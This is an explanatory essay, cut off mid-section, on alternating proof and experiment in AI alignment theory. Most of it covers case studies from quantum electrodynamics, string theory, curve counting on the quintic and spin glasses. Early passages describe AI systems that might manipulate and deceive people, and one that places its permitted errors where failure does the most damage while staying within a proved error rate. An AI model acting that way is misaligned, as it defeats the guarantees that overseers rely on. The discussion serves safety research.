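# Alternating proof and experiment in AI alignment theory

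## What it means to alternate proof and experiment

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Alignment theory is the mathematical part of that study. Theorists define what a safe or honest system would be and derive what follows from various ways of training one. Some of them alternate proof with experiment. They derive a result, test it on a real or simulated system, and use the outcome to decide what to derive next. Physicists have long worked this way, and more recently so have researchers who want to explain why deep learning (the training of large neural networks) succeeds. Other theorists test late or not at all, and they risk deriving a long series of abstract results, each dependent on the last, without checking whether the results still describe the intended system.

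The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works mostly on theory, points out that machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data and not from hand-written rules, can act as if they were pursuing goals that people find hard to identify or control. A powerful system that tried to manipulate and deceive people could do serious harm. The centre expects that modern training methods would lead to severe misalignment if scaled up to large enough computers and datasets. Developers might adapt in time, but the centre would rather have alignment methods ready in advance.

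An experiment gives information about the systems in the laboratory, while a proof guarantees a conclusion for every system that satisfies its assumptions, which may include systems that will not exist for years. This is why alignment theorists prove things about systems that nobody has built. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave a related reason in its alignment team's May 2025 research agenda, which says that tests on current models may be too weak a basis for safety, while full formal verification may be too hard to achieve. The team aims for a middle option it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process with enough resources (good enough human data, enough training time, a large enough network) will meet some specification.

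Working on paper is also fast. The Alignment Research Center is dissatisfied with any algorithm if its researchers can think of a plausible way it could eventually fail, so they can discard most ideas without running experiments. They concede that this may miss methods that work only because of some structure in realistic systems.

### Two questions about a theorem

A true theorem can mislead someone who applies it where its assumptions don't hold. In school geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but the proof assumes a flat surface. On a globe, a triangle can run from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back up to the pole. All three of its angles are right angles, so they add up to 270 degrees.

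An assumption gap is the difference between the object a theorem describes and the system people care about. Some gaps are harmless because the system lies well inside the theorem's regime of validity, the range of sizes, settings or conditions in which the theorem holds to useful accuracy. For example, someone laying out a football pitch can use plane geometry and ignore the curvature of the Earth because the pitch is small.

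Whether a theorem is true and whether its assumptions fit the intended system are therefore separate questions. The first is a question of logic, which mathematicians can answer by reading the proof or by writing it in a language such as Lean, whose software checks every inference. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the software can show that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they meant. Finding out whether the assumptions fit takes an experiment or some other observation of the world.

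Engineers who compute fluid flow make nearly the same distinction. Roache (1998) adopted the slogan that verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". The philosopher Eric Winsberg objects that the two are not separate in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), he argues that modellers seldom have equations that are simply right. They compromise between what describes the phenomenon best and what a computer can handle, and sometimes they choose equations whose errors cancel the errors of the computation, so the equations and the computation can only be judged together. Theorists face a milder version of this problem. They may choose an assumption because it makes the proof work, and a reader cannot tell from the proof which assumptions came from observation and which from convenience.

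An assumption that looks harmless can matter a great deal in alignment. Guarantees from learning theory, the mathematics of what an algorithm can learn from data, usually allow a small error rate, such as one request in a thousand. The standard theory assumes these errors are random, but UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced system could choose where to make them. It could then fail when failure would do the most damage, while staying within the proved error rate.

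### The cycle and its three kinds of check

Alternating proof and experiment is a cycle in which researchers derive a result, predict a number from it, measure that number, and revise the assumption that failed if the measurement disagrees. For example, a surveyor might measure a triangle with sides of a hundred kilometres and find that its angles add up to about 180.006 degrees, when the school theorem predicts exactly 180. The theorem's proof is valid, so the assumption that the surface is flat must be wrong. Assuming that the Earth is a sphere gives a new theorem, in which the excess over 180 degrees is proportional to the triangle's area, and the surveyor can test that prediction too. More precise surveys show that the sphere is also wrong, because the Earth bulges at the equator.

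A wrong prediction usually shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. If a theorist has added five assumptions since the last measurement, any of the five could be at fault, which is a reason to measure often.

Much of the theory in such programmes consists of heuristic derivations rather than proofs. A heuristic derivation is a calculation that uses unproved approximations to reach a definite prediction, and physicists rely on them constantly. The reasoning can fail as well as the assumptions, so a heuristic derivation needs a check more than a proof does. A check is a measurement, simulation or independent calculation that could have contradicted the theory.

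Measuring nature, as the surveyor does, tests the reasoning, the approximations and the picture of the world all at once. It can also be slow, expensive and noisy.

Simulating a fully specified system tests less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that approximates a mathematical model's behaviour step by step. Running a model's equations can refute a theorist's formula for how they behave, but it cannot refute the equations themselves, because the program is built on them. The program may also contain errors, so its users compare its output with special cases that they can solve exactly, and check whether the output converges as they divide time and space more finely.

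An independent calculation finds the same quantity by a different method. For example, a mathematician can compute π from an infinite series, then check the result by drawing a circle that just fits inside a square and picking random points in the square. The share of points that land in the circle approaches π/4. With ten thousand points, the estimate of π is typically off by one or two hundredths, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many points. This is an example of sampling, which means estimating an average by running a system on randomly drawn inputs. If the two results agree, an error in the reasoning is unlikely, but the agreement is not evidence about nature.

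### Neural networks as objects of study

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum. In an example from the Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a unit receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and has weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.67. The rule in this example keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Another unit in the same layer has a sum of −3.02, so it outputs 0. The width of a network is the number of units in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

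Training sets the weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data, and gradient descent lowers it by many small adjustments. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight grew, and moves every weight the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

A toy model, a system simple enough to solve or measure fully, illustrates this. Suppose the network has a single weight *w* and the loss is (*w* − 3)², which is lowest at *w* = 3. The gradient is 2(*w* − 3), so each training step multiplies the distance to 3 by 1 − 2*s*, where *s* is the step size. With *s* = 0.25, the distance should halve at every step, and running the procedure from *w* = 0 does give 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on. With *s* above 1, each step lands further from 3 than it started, and training never settles.

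Some training has no correct answers to compare the system's outputs with. In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions and receives a reward, a score for how well they turned out, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning on language models, networks first trained to predict the next piece of a text.

Neural networks are unusually good subjects for simulation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that scientists studying many complex systems must infer the governing equations from observations, whereas deep learning researchers start with them. The architecture, data, loss and update rule are all explicit, and anyone running the training can record every weight and intermediate value. They argue that complexity, not opacity, stands in the way of a theory. The weights interact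 nonlinearly, and although researchers can inspect every training example, nobody has a simple mathematical description of the data as a whole. They want every major development of a theory to pass an experimental test, and they want the theorists to say where it stops working.

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains why artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains. Neuroscientists can record from only some neurons, with noise, and each brain they study is different. A network researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, switch off single neurons to see what changes, and send a colleague an exact copy of the network.

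A theorist with a formula for how a given network behaves can test it on that network directly, whereas a simulated storm is only a model of a real one. But the network tested may differ greatly from the one the theory is meant for. The toy model's loss is convex, which means it is shaped like a single bowl, and the standard theorems about when training gets close to the best result assume this kind of shape. The losses of real networks are not convex. The intended system may also be much larger than any available now, or not yet built, and alignment researchers dispute how far present systems can stand in for it.

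### Von Neumann's warning

Mathematicians worried about losing touch with experience long before anyone trained large networks. The best-known warning is in von Neumann's *The Mathematician* (1947). He thought that mathematical ideas originate in experience, but that taste then decides most of what people work on. A subject that has moved far from its empirical source is "in danger of degeneration", especially in a second or third generation that is connected to reality only indirectly. The danger is that it will follow the line of least resistance and split into many insignificant branches. He thought a field may stay healthy if neighbouring fields keep closer empirical ties or if people of exceptional taste lead it. Otherwise, the only remedy he saw was to bring in fresh ideas from experience.

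This is an experienced practitioner's judgement more than a finding. He named no field that had degenerated, saying examples would be too technical, and he gave evidence that points the other way. Mathematicians developed differential geometry and group theory with almost no thought of application, and physicists later found both very useful, one after a decade and the other after a century. He worried that remote mathematics becomes trivial, not false. Alignment theorists have the further worry that someone might take a true but irrelevant theorem as assurance that a system is safe.

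Von Neumann wrote that physicists get their problems from outside, usually when an experiment contradicts the accepted theory, and they have to resolve the contradiction. A mathematician who gets stuck is free to turn to something else. Like physicists, alignment theorists get their aim from outside, but fewer experiments contradict their theories. This can leave them unsure which problems matter most. According to UK AISI, researchers in that position concentrate on problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that must be solved to reach the overall goal.

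### Six steps, with and without checks

A chain of reasoning can stop describing its subject after only a few steps, even when each step is likely to be right. Suppose an argument has six steps, and each independently has a 0.8 chance of fitting the real system. The chance that all six fit is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so the finished argument probably describes something other than the intended system.

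Now suppose each step is followed by a check that sound steps pass 95% of the time and unsound steps pass 30% of the time. Out of 100 steps, 80 are sound and 76 of those pass, while 20 are unsound and 6 of those pass. So 76 of the 82 passing steps are sound, or about 0.93. If all six steps of an argument pass, the chance that all six are sound is 0.63.

Most arguments will not get that far at the first attempt, since about 70% of six-step chains fail at least one check. But a failure is informative, because of the 18 steps in every 100 that fail, 14 are unsound. The theorist also knows which step to look at before building on it, which a single test at the end of the chain would not show.

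The benefit depends heavily on how often unsound steps pass the checks. If they pass 80% of the time instead of 30%, a step that passes has only a 0.83 chance of being sound, and the chance that six such steps are all sound falls from 0.63 to 0.32, hardly better than with no checks at all. Weak checks of this sort are common, if the philosopher Wendy Parker is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker complains that much evaluation of simulations amounts to comparing the output with the observations. She would ask how likely the same result would have been if the hypothesis were false, which here is the rate at which unsound steps pass.

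These figures assume that errors are independent. Dependence among the steps can help. If all six rest on one shared assumption, they all fit or all fail together, and the chance that all of them fit is 0.8 rather than 0.26. But dependence among the checks does harm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) reports a million tests on 27 versions of one program, written separately by programmers at two universities. The versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written proof checkers on any proof that might be deceptive, but they still list a bug common to all the checkers as a remaining risk. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems for outside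 researchers, raises the same difficulty about arguments that AI systems supply, since many pieces of evidence that look separate may come from one source.

In alignment theory, an obvious shared blind spot is network size. Suppose all six checks use small networks, and there is a one in five chance that large networks differ in a way that matters to the argument but can't be revealed by testing small ones. Then 0.63 is only the chance that the argument describes small networks, and the chance that it also describes large ones is 0.8 × 0.63, or about 0.5. Better tests on small networks would raise the 0.63, but the chance that the argument describes both can't exceed 0.8 until someone tests a large network.

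## Quantum electrodynamics and string theory: physics with and without measurements

Quantum electrodynamics is the theory of how electrons and other charged particles interact with light. Between 1947 and 1949, physicists turned it from a theory that often gave infinite answers into one that gave accurate ones, using new measurements to decide which problems to solve. String theory is an attempt to describe gravity together with the other forces. Physicists have developed it since the 1970s with almost no measurements to guide them, so they have relied on mathematics to check their work.

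### The infinities

In 1928 Paul Dirac published an equation for the electron that led to two exact predictions. An electron acts as a tiny magnet, and a number called *g* relates the magnet's strength to the electron's spin. Dirac's equation gives *g* = 2. It also implies that the 2S½ and 2P½ states of the hydrogen atom have the same energy.

The equation leaves out the effect of the electron's own electromagnetic field. Theorists tried to add this effect as a series of corrections in powers of the fine-structure constant α, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electric forces. Each correction should have been much smaller than the last. But in these calculations the electron emits and reabsorbs light, and the contributions of every possible wavelength must be added up. There is no shortest wavelength, and the sum grows without limit. *History and Some Aspects of the Lamb Shift*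 recounts that physicists got an infinite shift when they applied the rules to the hydrogen levels.

Experiments in the 1930s were of little help. Hydrogen atoms in a gas move quickly, and their motion blurs the spectral lines by more than the gaps physicists wanted to see. *Fine Structure of the Hydrogen Atom by a Microwave Method* (Lamb and Retherford, 1947) reports that some spectroscopists confirmed Dirac's theory and others found discrepancies of up to eight percent. Simon Pasternack suggested in 1938 that the S level was slightly higher than Dirac's theory predicted, but the data were too blurred to show whether he was right.

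### The measurements of 1947

Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford avoided the blurring by using microwave techniques developed during the Second World War. They split hydrogen molecules into atoms in a hot oven and fired electrons across the jet of atoms, which put about one atom in a hundred million into the 2S½ state. An undisturbed atom stays in that state for about a seventh of a second, long enough to fly to a metal target and knock out an electron. An atom in a 2P state decays within a few billionths of a second, before it can reach the target. So when microwaves of the right frequency pushed atoms from 2S½ into a 2P state, the current from the target dropped. Lamb and Retherford kept the frequency fixed and varied a magnetic field, which shifts the levels by known amounts, until the current dropped.

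They concluded that the 2S½ level lies about 1,000 megahertz above 2P½, whereas Dirac's theory gives no difference. Physicists discussed the result at a conference on Shelter Island, New York, in June 1947. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers had an idea for avoiding the infinity. Any measurement of an electron's mass already includes the effect of the electron's own field, so a theorist who uses the measured mass should not count that effect again. According to Physics Today's *Hans Bethe and quantum electrodynamics*, Kramers could carry this out for a simple model but not for a real hydrogen atom, and Hans Bethe did it for hydrogen after the meeting, on a train from New York to Schenectady.

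Bethe subtracted the self-energy of a free electron from that of an electron in the atom. The difference still grew without limit, but only logarithmically, and he guessed that a relativistic theory would cut it off at about the energy contained in the electron's mass. This gave 136 megahertz times a logarithm equal to 7.63, or about 1,040 megahertz. The guess was an obvious weak point in this heuristic derivation, but doubling the cut-off energy would have added only 136 × ln 2, or about 94 megahertz. Relativistic calculations published in 1949 did not need the guess and gave 1,051 and 1,052 megahertz.

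Experimenters at Shelter Island had also reported an anomaly in hydrogen's hyperfine structure, the small splitting caused by the magnetism of the nucleus. The biographical article *Julian Schwinger* says that Schwinger immediately suspected a change in the electron's own magnetism. By December 1947 he had calculated that the electron's *g*/2 is 1 + α/2π, or about 1.00116, rather than 1.

In *The Magnetic Moment of the Electron* (1948), Kusch and Foley measured the same quantity in gallium, indium and sodium atoms. The electron's spin and orbital motion contribute to the magnetism of these atoms in different proportions, so comparing the atoms in the same magnetic field separates the two contributions. They found 1.00119 ± 0.00005, in agreement with Schwinger. This was a stricter test than the comparison with Bethe's number because Schwinger's formula has no guessed cut-off and contains only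 α, which physicists already knew from other experiments. The discrepancy had turned up by accident in work with molecular beams, which Kusch, in *The Electron Dipole Moment*, said had managed to "answer an unasked question".

### Dyson's argument for the method and his argument against the series

These successes covered only the first correction. In two papers of 1949, Freeman Dyson argued that the same subtraction works at every order in α. Richard Feynman had represented each term of the series by diagrams in which lines stand for electrons and particles of light. Dyson counted how fast the integral for a diagram grows at short wavelengths, and got

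D = 4 − (3/2)E − P

where E is the number of electron lines entering or leaving the diagram and P is the number of light lines. A diagram with negative D has no infinity of its own, though it may contain smaller diagrams that do. The formula does not depend on how many powers of α the diagram carries, so only a few kinds of diagram can be the source of infinities, however far the calculation goes. The infinities in those diagrams either cancel or amount to changes in the electron's mass and charge, which theorists replace with the measured values. Dyson's treatment of diagrams whose infinite parts overlap was incomplete, and Abdus Salam and Steven Weinberg did much of the work of filling the gap, in 1951 and 1960.

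In 1952 Dyson argued that this series has no finite sum, even though each of its terms is finite. If the series converged for some positive value of α, it would also converge for small negative values, since a power series converges symmetrically around zero. But if α were negative, like charges would attract. Empty space would then be unstable, because electrons could appear in one place and their antiparticles in another, and each group would release energy without limit by drawing together. The series therefore has no well-behaved answer to converge to when α is negative, so it diverges for positive α too. Dyson estimated that the terms shrink until around the 137th and then grow.

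The argument is physical, not a proof, but physicists generally accept it. It means that the best-tested theory in physics still lacks a full mathematical construction: nobody has defined, in four-dimensional space-time, the exact object that the series approximates. In practice the early terms are excellent. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, list the first five for the muon, a particle like the electron but about 207 times as heavy. Multiplying each coefficient by its power of α/π, which is about 0.00232, gives these contributions to *a* = (*g* − 2)/2:

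| Power of α/π | Coefficient | Contribution, in units of 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 116,140,973 |
| 2 | 0.766 | 413,218 |
| 3 | 24.05 | 30,142 |
| 4 | 130.9 | 381 |
| 5 | 750.2 | 5 |

The coefficients grow mainly because the muon is so much heavier than the electron, and the contributions still shrink quickly.

A term can be proven finite and still be miscalculated. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll published −2.973 as the second coefficient for the electron. Their method was right, but they made a mistake in the arithmetic. Physicists rechecked the calculation only after a 1956 measurement by Peter Franken and Sidney Liebes disagreed with the resulting prediction. In 1957 André Petermann and Charles Sommerfield separately recalculated the coefficient as −0.328.

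Measurements of α now limit the precision of the electron test. Two experiments, one measuring the recoil of caesium atoms and the other of rubidium atoms, give values of α that differ by 5.5 standard deviations, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet both values agree to within one part in a billion with the α that physicists infer from the electron's magnetism.

### The muon dispute

Undiscovered heavy particles would slightly change the magnetism of both electrons and muons. In most models the effect grows with the square of the affected particle's mass, so the muon is about 43,000 times as sensitive as the electron. Experimenters send muons around a magnetic ring and compare how fast the muons' spins turn with how fast the muons circulate. The difference between the two rates is proportional to *a* and would be zero if *g* were exactly 2.

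Brookhaven National Laboratory first reported a mismatch with the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. *A New Precise Measurement of the Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* gives the discrepancy as 2.6 times the combined uncertainty. In 2001, Marc Knecht and Andreas Nyffeler found that earlier theorists had made a sign error in one small contribution, and correcting it reduced the discrepancy to about 1.6 times the uncertainty. Better data and calculations later increased it again. Fermilab repeated the experiment with the same ring and new detectors, and confirmed Brookhaven's value. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021) puts the discrepancy for the two experiments together at 4.2 times the combined uncertainty.

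Many physicists hoped that this was a sign of new particles. But most of the uncertainty in the prediction comes from hadronic vacuum polarisation, in which light briefly turns into particles made of quarks. This effect contributes only about 7,000 of the 116.6 million units of 10⁻¹¹ in *a*, but it is hard to calculate because a series in powers of the coupling fails for the strong force, which binds quarks. Theorists had therefore inferred it from experiments that smash electrons into positrons and count the resulting quark-based particles. They could also simulate the strong force on a grid of points in space and time, a method known as lattice calculation, but for years this was too imprecise to compete.

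In 2021 a group known as BMW published a lattice result with an uncertainty below one percent, and it was higher than the value inferred from collisions. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, describe the group's work as "completely eliminating the tension". Their latest figure has an uncertainty of 0.45 percent, though as *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) points out, a small part of the figure still comes from low-energy collision data. CMD-3, an experiment in Novosibirsk, remeasured the most important collision process and got a result that disagrees with those of older experiments, in one case by more than five standard deviations.

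The theorists who maintain the consensus prediction changed their method in response. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, judged that the collision data disagreed too much to average, and used lattice results instead. The prediction moved by more than its previously stated uncertainty. Fermilab announced its final measurement in June 2025, within days of the revised prediction:

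| | *a*, in units of 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|
| Measured (world average) | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 |
| Predicted | 116,592,033 ± 62 |
| Difference | 38 ± 63 |

The experiment was meant to find a fault in the Standard Model, but it seems to have exposed one in how theorists had calculated the model's consequences. Theorists looked there partly because they trusted the measurement. Two laboratories had obtained consistent results, and the Fermilab analysts kept the true frequency hidden from themselves until they had settled every correction, so they could not steer towards an expected answer. In *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) disclose a sign error in one of their earlier corrections, which was small compared with the disputed gap between theory and measurement.

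Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) explains that nobody has shown what was wrong with the older calculations, which rested on real data. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) calculated a related, smaller quantity and found a gap of 4.6 standard deviations from values based on the collision data without CMD-3. One possible cause is the software that experimenters use to correct for emitted light. Hertzog and Hoferichter report that some of it treated the pion, a particle made of quarks, as a point, and that CMD-3 could not reproduce one feature of its data until theorists allowed for the pion's structure. It is still unknown whether similar corrections would reconcile the older experiments. A planned experiment at CERN, MUonE, would measure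 the disputed contribution in a third way, by scattering muons off electrons. Since the prediction is about four times less precise than the measurement, comparing the two could still miss a small effect of new particles.

### Why string theorists have so few measurements

String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings. Different vibrations appear as different particles, and one of these particles has the properties of the graviton, which would carry gravity. This attracted physicists because the subtraction that removes infinities from quantum electrodynamics fails for gravity, where each order in the series produces new kinds of infinity that a few measured constants cannot absorb.

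In the standard versions of string theory, strings become detectable near the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts, where gravity between particles becomes as strong as the other forces. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN reaches about 1.4 × 10⁴ gigaelectronvolts, roughly 10¹⁵ times less. A ring with magnets of the same strength would have to be about 2,500 light years around to reach the Planck energy. Some versions predict effects at much lower energies, but the collider has found none.

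Low-energy predictions are also hard to extract. The theory needs ten dimensions of space and time, six of which must be curled up too small to see. There may be 10⁵⁰⁰ or more ways to curl them up, each of which would give a world with different particles and forces. If an experiment rules out one arrangement, a theorist can move to another. String theorists have had no measurement like Lamb's 1,000 megahertz to help them work out which assumptions to revise.

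### Counting curves on the quintic

The six curled-up dimensions of string theory usually form a shape called a Calabi–Yau space. Around 1990, physicists were surprised to find that two very different Calabi–Yau spaces can produce the same physics. They called such pairs mirrors. A calculation that is very hard on one shape may become easy on its mirror.

Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes applied this in 1991 to the quintic, the shape defined by a single equation of degree five. Geometers wanted to count the rational curves of each degree on the quintic, which are the curves that a single parameter can trace out. They had known since the nineteenth century that there are 2,875 of degree 1, which are straight lines. In 1986 Sheldon Katz showed that there are 609,250 of degree 2, but degree 3 was beyond the available methods.

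On the mirror, the four physicists needed only the solutions of a differential equation, one of which is a series whose *n*th coefficient is (5*n*)!/(*n*!)⁵. After a change of variable, the answer for the quintic took the form

5 + 2,875*q* + 4,876,875*q*² + 8,564,575,000*q*³ + …

The physics implies that each curve of degree *d* adds *d*³ to the coefficient of *q*ᵈ and to every later coefficient whose power is a multiple of *d*. The *q*² coefficient should then be 2,875 plus 8 times the number of degree-2 curves, which makes that number 609,250, as Katz had found. The *q*³ coefficient should be 2,875 plus 27 times the number of degree-3 curves, which makes that number 317,206,375. A wrong formula would probably not have given whole numbers after dividing by 8 and 27.

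Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, two Norwegian mathematicians, had meanwhile written a computer program to count the degree-3 curves by established methods, and it gave 2,682,549,425. Mathematicians had reason to trust that number over one from an unproved correspondence between shapes. But the two checked their program, found an error, and after correcting it got 317,206,375. As with the muon, the mismatch had exposed an error in the result that had looked more secure.

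The physicists' method also produced the counts for every higher degree, and mathematicians tried to learn why it worked. In 1994, Maxim Kontsevich developed much of the mathematics they needed. Alexander Givental published a proof of the formula in 1996, and Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau published another in 1997.

### Jaffe and Quinn on speculative mathematics

While those proofs were still missing, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn asked in *"Theoretical Mathematics"* (1993) whether such borrowing from physics was good for mathematics. They compared proof to experiment. Physicists divide their work between theorists, who speculate, and experimenters, who test the speculation. Mathematicians have no laboratory, so they have to test theirs by proof. Jaffe and Quinn welcomed speculation but feared that if people stopped checking it, later mathematicians would not know which results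 were safe to build on, and would have little reason to supply a missing proof if the first person to announce the result had already taken the credit. As a warning, they cited the Italian school of algebraic geometry, whose intuitive methods became unreliable in the early twentieth century. They wanted authors to label conjectures clearly, and they wanted a large share of the credit to go to those who prove them.

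One of their examples was William Thurston, who had announced a sweeping result about three-dimensional shapes without publishing a complete proof. He replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding, and that proofs are one means of doing so. Early in his career he had proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Others then left the subject, partly because they thought he would finish it and partly because his papers were hard to learn from. With three-dimensional shapes he focused on teaching people the ideas, and many of them went on to prove new results. He also thought mathematics is reliable mainly because people who understand a subject examine one another's ideas critically, and less because they check formal arguments line by line.

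The quintic gives some support to both sides. The speculation was right, and it gave mathematicians a new field. But agreement with an independent count is what persuaded them, and later proofs showed where the formula holds. Thurston's own conjecture was also right, and Grigori Perelman proved its full form in 2002 and 2003. But people remember the successes, and neither paper includes a count of speculative programmes that failed.

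### From a mathematical check to a claim about nature

If proof is the experiment of mathematics, string theory has passed an impressive one, but that experiment tested a claim about geometry. The quintic has 317,206,375 degree-3 curves whether or not the world contains strings. So if the mathematics of mirror symmetry is sound, string theory's prediction was equally likely to match that number in either case.

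Such a check can still provide indirect evidence about nature, because an inconsistent theory cannot be true. Suppose someone gives string theory a 50% chance of being consistent, and a 10% chance of being true if it is consistent. They should then give it a 5% chance of being true. Even a complete proof of consistency would raise that only to 10%. The quintic calculation was far from a complete proof, so it should have raised this person's estimate by less.

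Some mathematical checks have a closer link to observation. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the string states of certain idealised black holes. Their count gave the same entropy (a measure of the number of hidden internal arrangements) that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived without strings in the 1970s. The earlier derivation combines general relativity with quantum theory. Experimenters have tested both theories extensively, though never together near a black hole, so the agreement is some evidence that string theory joins the two correctly. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had measured a black hole's entropy.

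Critics think that physicists have let such successes stand in for tests. In *Not Even Wrong* (2006), Peter Woit argued that string theory makes no definite prediction and so cannot be shown to be false. Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) put much of the blame on how physicists allocate jobs and prestige, which he thought had denied support to rival approaches to quantum gravity. In *Nature* in 2014, George Ellis and Joseph Silk objected to proposals to accept a theory because it is elegant and explains a great deal. They feared that weakening the demand for tests would damage public trust in science, and wanted theorists to say what observation would persuade them to abandon a theory.

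The philosopher Richard Dawid defended string theorists in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). He argued that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before they test it, and he gave three. The first is that they have searched hard for alternatives without finding a satisfactory one. The second is that the theory explains things it was not built to explain, such as black-hole entropy. The third is that earlier theories in particle physics with similar support, such as the one that predicted the Higgs boson, later passed their tests. He did not claim that these reasons make experiments unnecessary.

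With Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, Dawid proved in 2015 that, under certain assumptions, failing to find alternatives to a theory raises its probability. The size of the increase depends on the search. Suppose string theory is equally likely to have no serious rival or several. If physicists would find no rival 90% of the time when none exists and 30% of the time when several do, their failure raises the chance that there is none from 50% to 75%. If Smolin is right that few people were given the chance to look, the 30% might be nearer 80%, and the chance would rise only to 53%. The theorem holds in both cases. The disagreement is about how often physicists would fail to find rivals that exist, which nobody has measured.

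The track record is also mixed. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that unites three of the four known forces and implies that protons occasionally decay. In the 1980s experimenters watched large tanks of water for such decays, saw none, and ruled out the theory's simplest form. Dawid can reply that this theory had more rivals than string theory has. But his argument from past success needs a fair list of theories that had similar support before they were tested, and physicists know how those theories turned out only because experimenters could test them.

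## Spin glasses: a physicists' formula tested by simulation and proved decades later

A spin glass is a magnetic alloy, such as gold with a few percent of iron, in which the iron atoms' magnetic moments freeze in seemingly random directions as the alloy cools. Physicists who tried to explain this in the 1970s used a calculation that nobody could justify, and their first answer was wrong. But they could check their answers by simulating the model on a computer. They had the right formula by 1980, and mathematicians proved it in the 2000s. In 1989, the same kind of calculation led to a prediction about how much a very simple neural network can store, which mathematicians finished proving in 2026.

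### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

The iron atoms affect each other through the gold between them. The distance between two atoms determines whether the pair has less energy when their moments point the same way or opposite ways. In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson replaced the alloy with a lattice of magnetic moments, or spins, in which neighbours interact with random strengths and signs. They had to make several unproved assumptions to calculate anything. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (2025) recall in *50 years of spin glass theory* that David Sherrington wanted to test those assumptions on a model he expected to solve exactly. In the model he and Scott Kirkpatrick published later in 1975, every spin interacts with every other, so distance plays no part.

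The model has *N* spins, and each spin σᵢ is either +1 or −1. The energy of an arrangement is

*E* = −(1/√*N*) × the sum over all pairs of *g*ᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where the couplings *g*ᵢⱼ are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A positive coupling favours equal spins and a negative one favours opposite spins. No arrangement can satisfy every pair. If A and B should agree, B and C should agree, and A and C should differ, at least one of the three pairs must lose out.

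The problem is to find the lowest possible energy per spin when *N* is very large. Physicists expected almost every draw of the couplings to give nearly the same value. They could not find it by trying every arrangement of the spins, because there are 2ᴺ of them.

### The replica method

Physicists usually approach such a problem through the partition function *Z*, which is the sum of exp(−*E*/*T*) over all arrangements at temperature *T*. As *T* falls, the arrangement with the lowest energy dominates the sum, and −*T* log *Z* approaches its energy. So they needed the average of log *Z* over the random couplings. The average of *Z* itself is easy to calculate but misleading, since a few rare draws with an enormous *Z* can dominate it. The replica method gets from one to the other with the identity

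log *Z* = the limit of (*Z*ⁿ − 1)/*n* as *n* → 0

which is true for any positive *Z*. With *Z* = 10 and *n* = 0.01, for example, the right-hand side is 2.33, and log 10 is 2.30. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's calculation then went as follows:

1. When *n* is a whole number, *Z*ⁿ is the partition function of *n* copies of the system, called replicas, that share the same couplings. Its average over the couplings is an exact calculation.
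2. The average depends only on the overlaps between replicas. The overlap of two replicas is 1 if all their spins agree and 0 if they agree on half. For large *N*, a single set of overlaps dominates the result.
3. Every pair of replicas has the same overlap, *q*. This is an assumption, known as replica symmetry.
4. The resulting formula contains *n* as an ordinary number, so let *n* shrink to 0.

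Nothing justifies the last step. Half a replica has no meaning, and a formula's values at whole numbers do not determine its values in between. For example, adding sin(π*n*), which is zero at every whole number, would change the final answer by π. Parisi (2023) says in *Nobel Lecture* that "it is clear that we are cheating". Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, points out that the method also swaps two limits by letting *N* grow without bound before *n* shrinks. The assumption of equal overlaps looked harmless by comparison. The replicas are identical copies with arbitrary labels, so there seemed to be no reason for one pair to differ from another.

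### An impossible entropy

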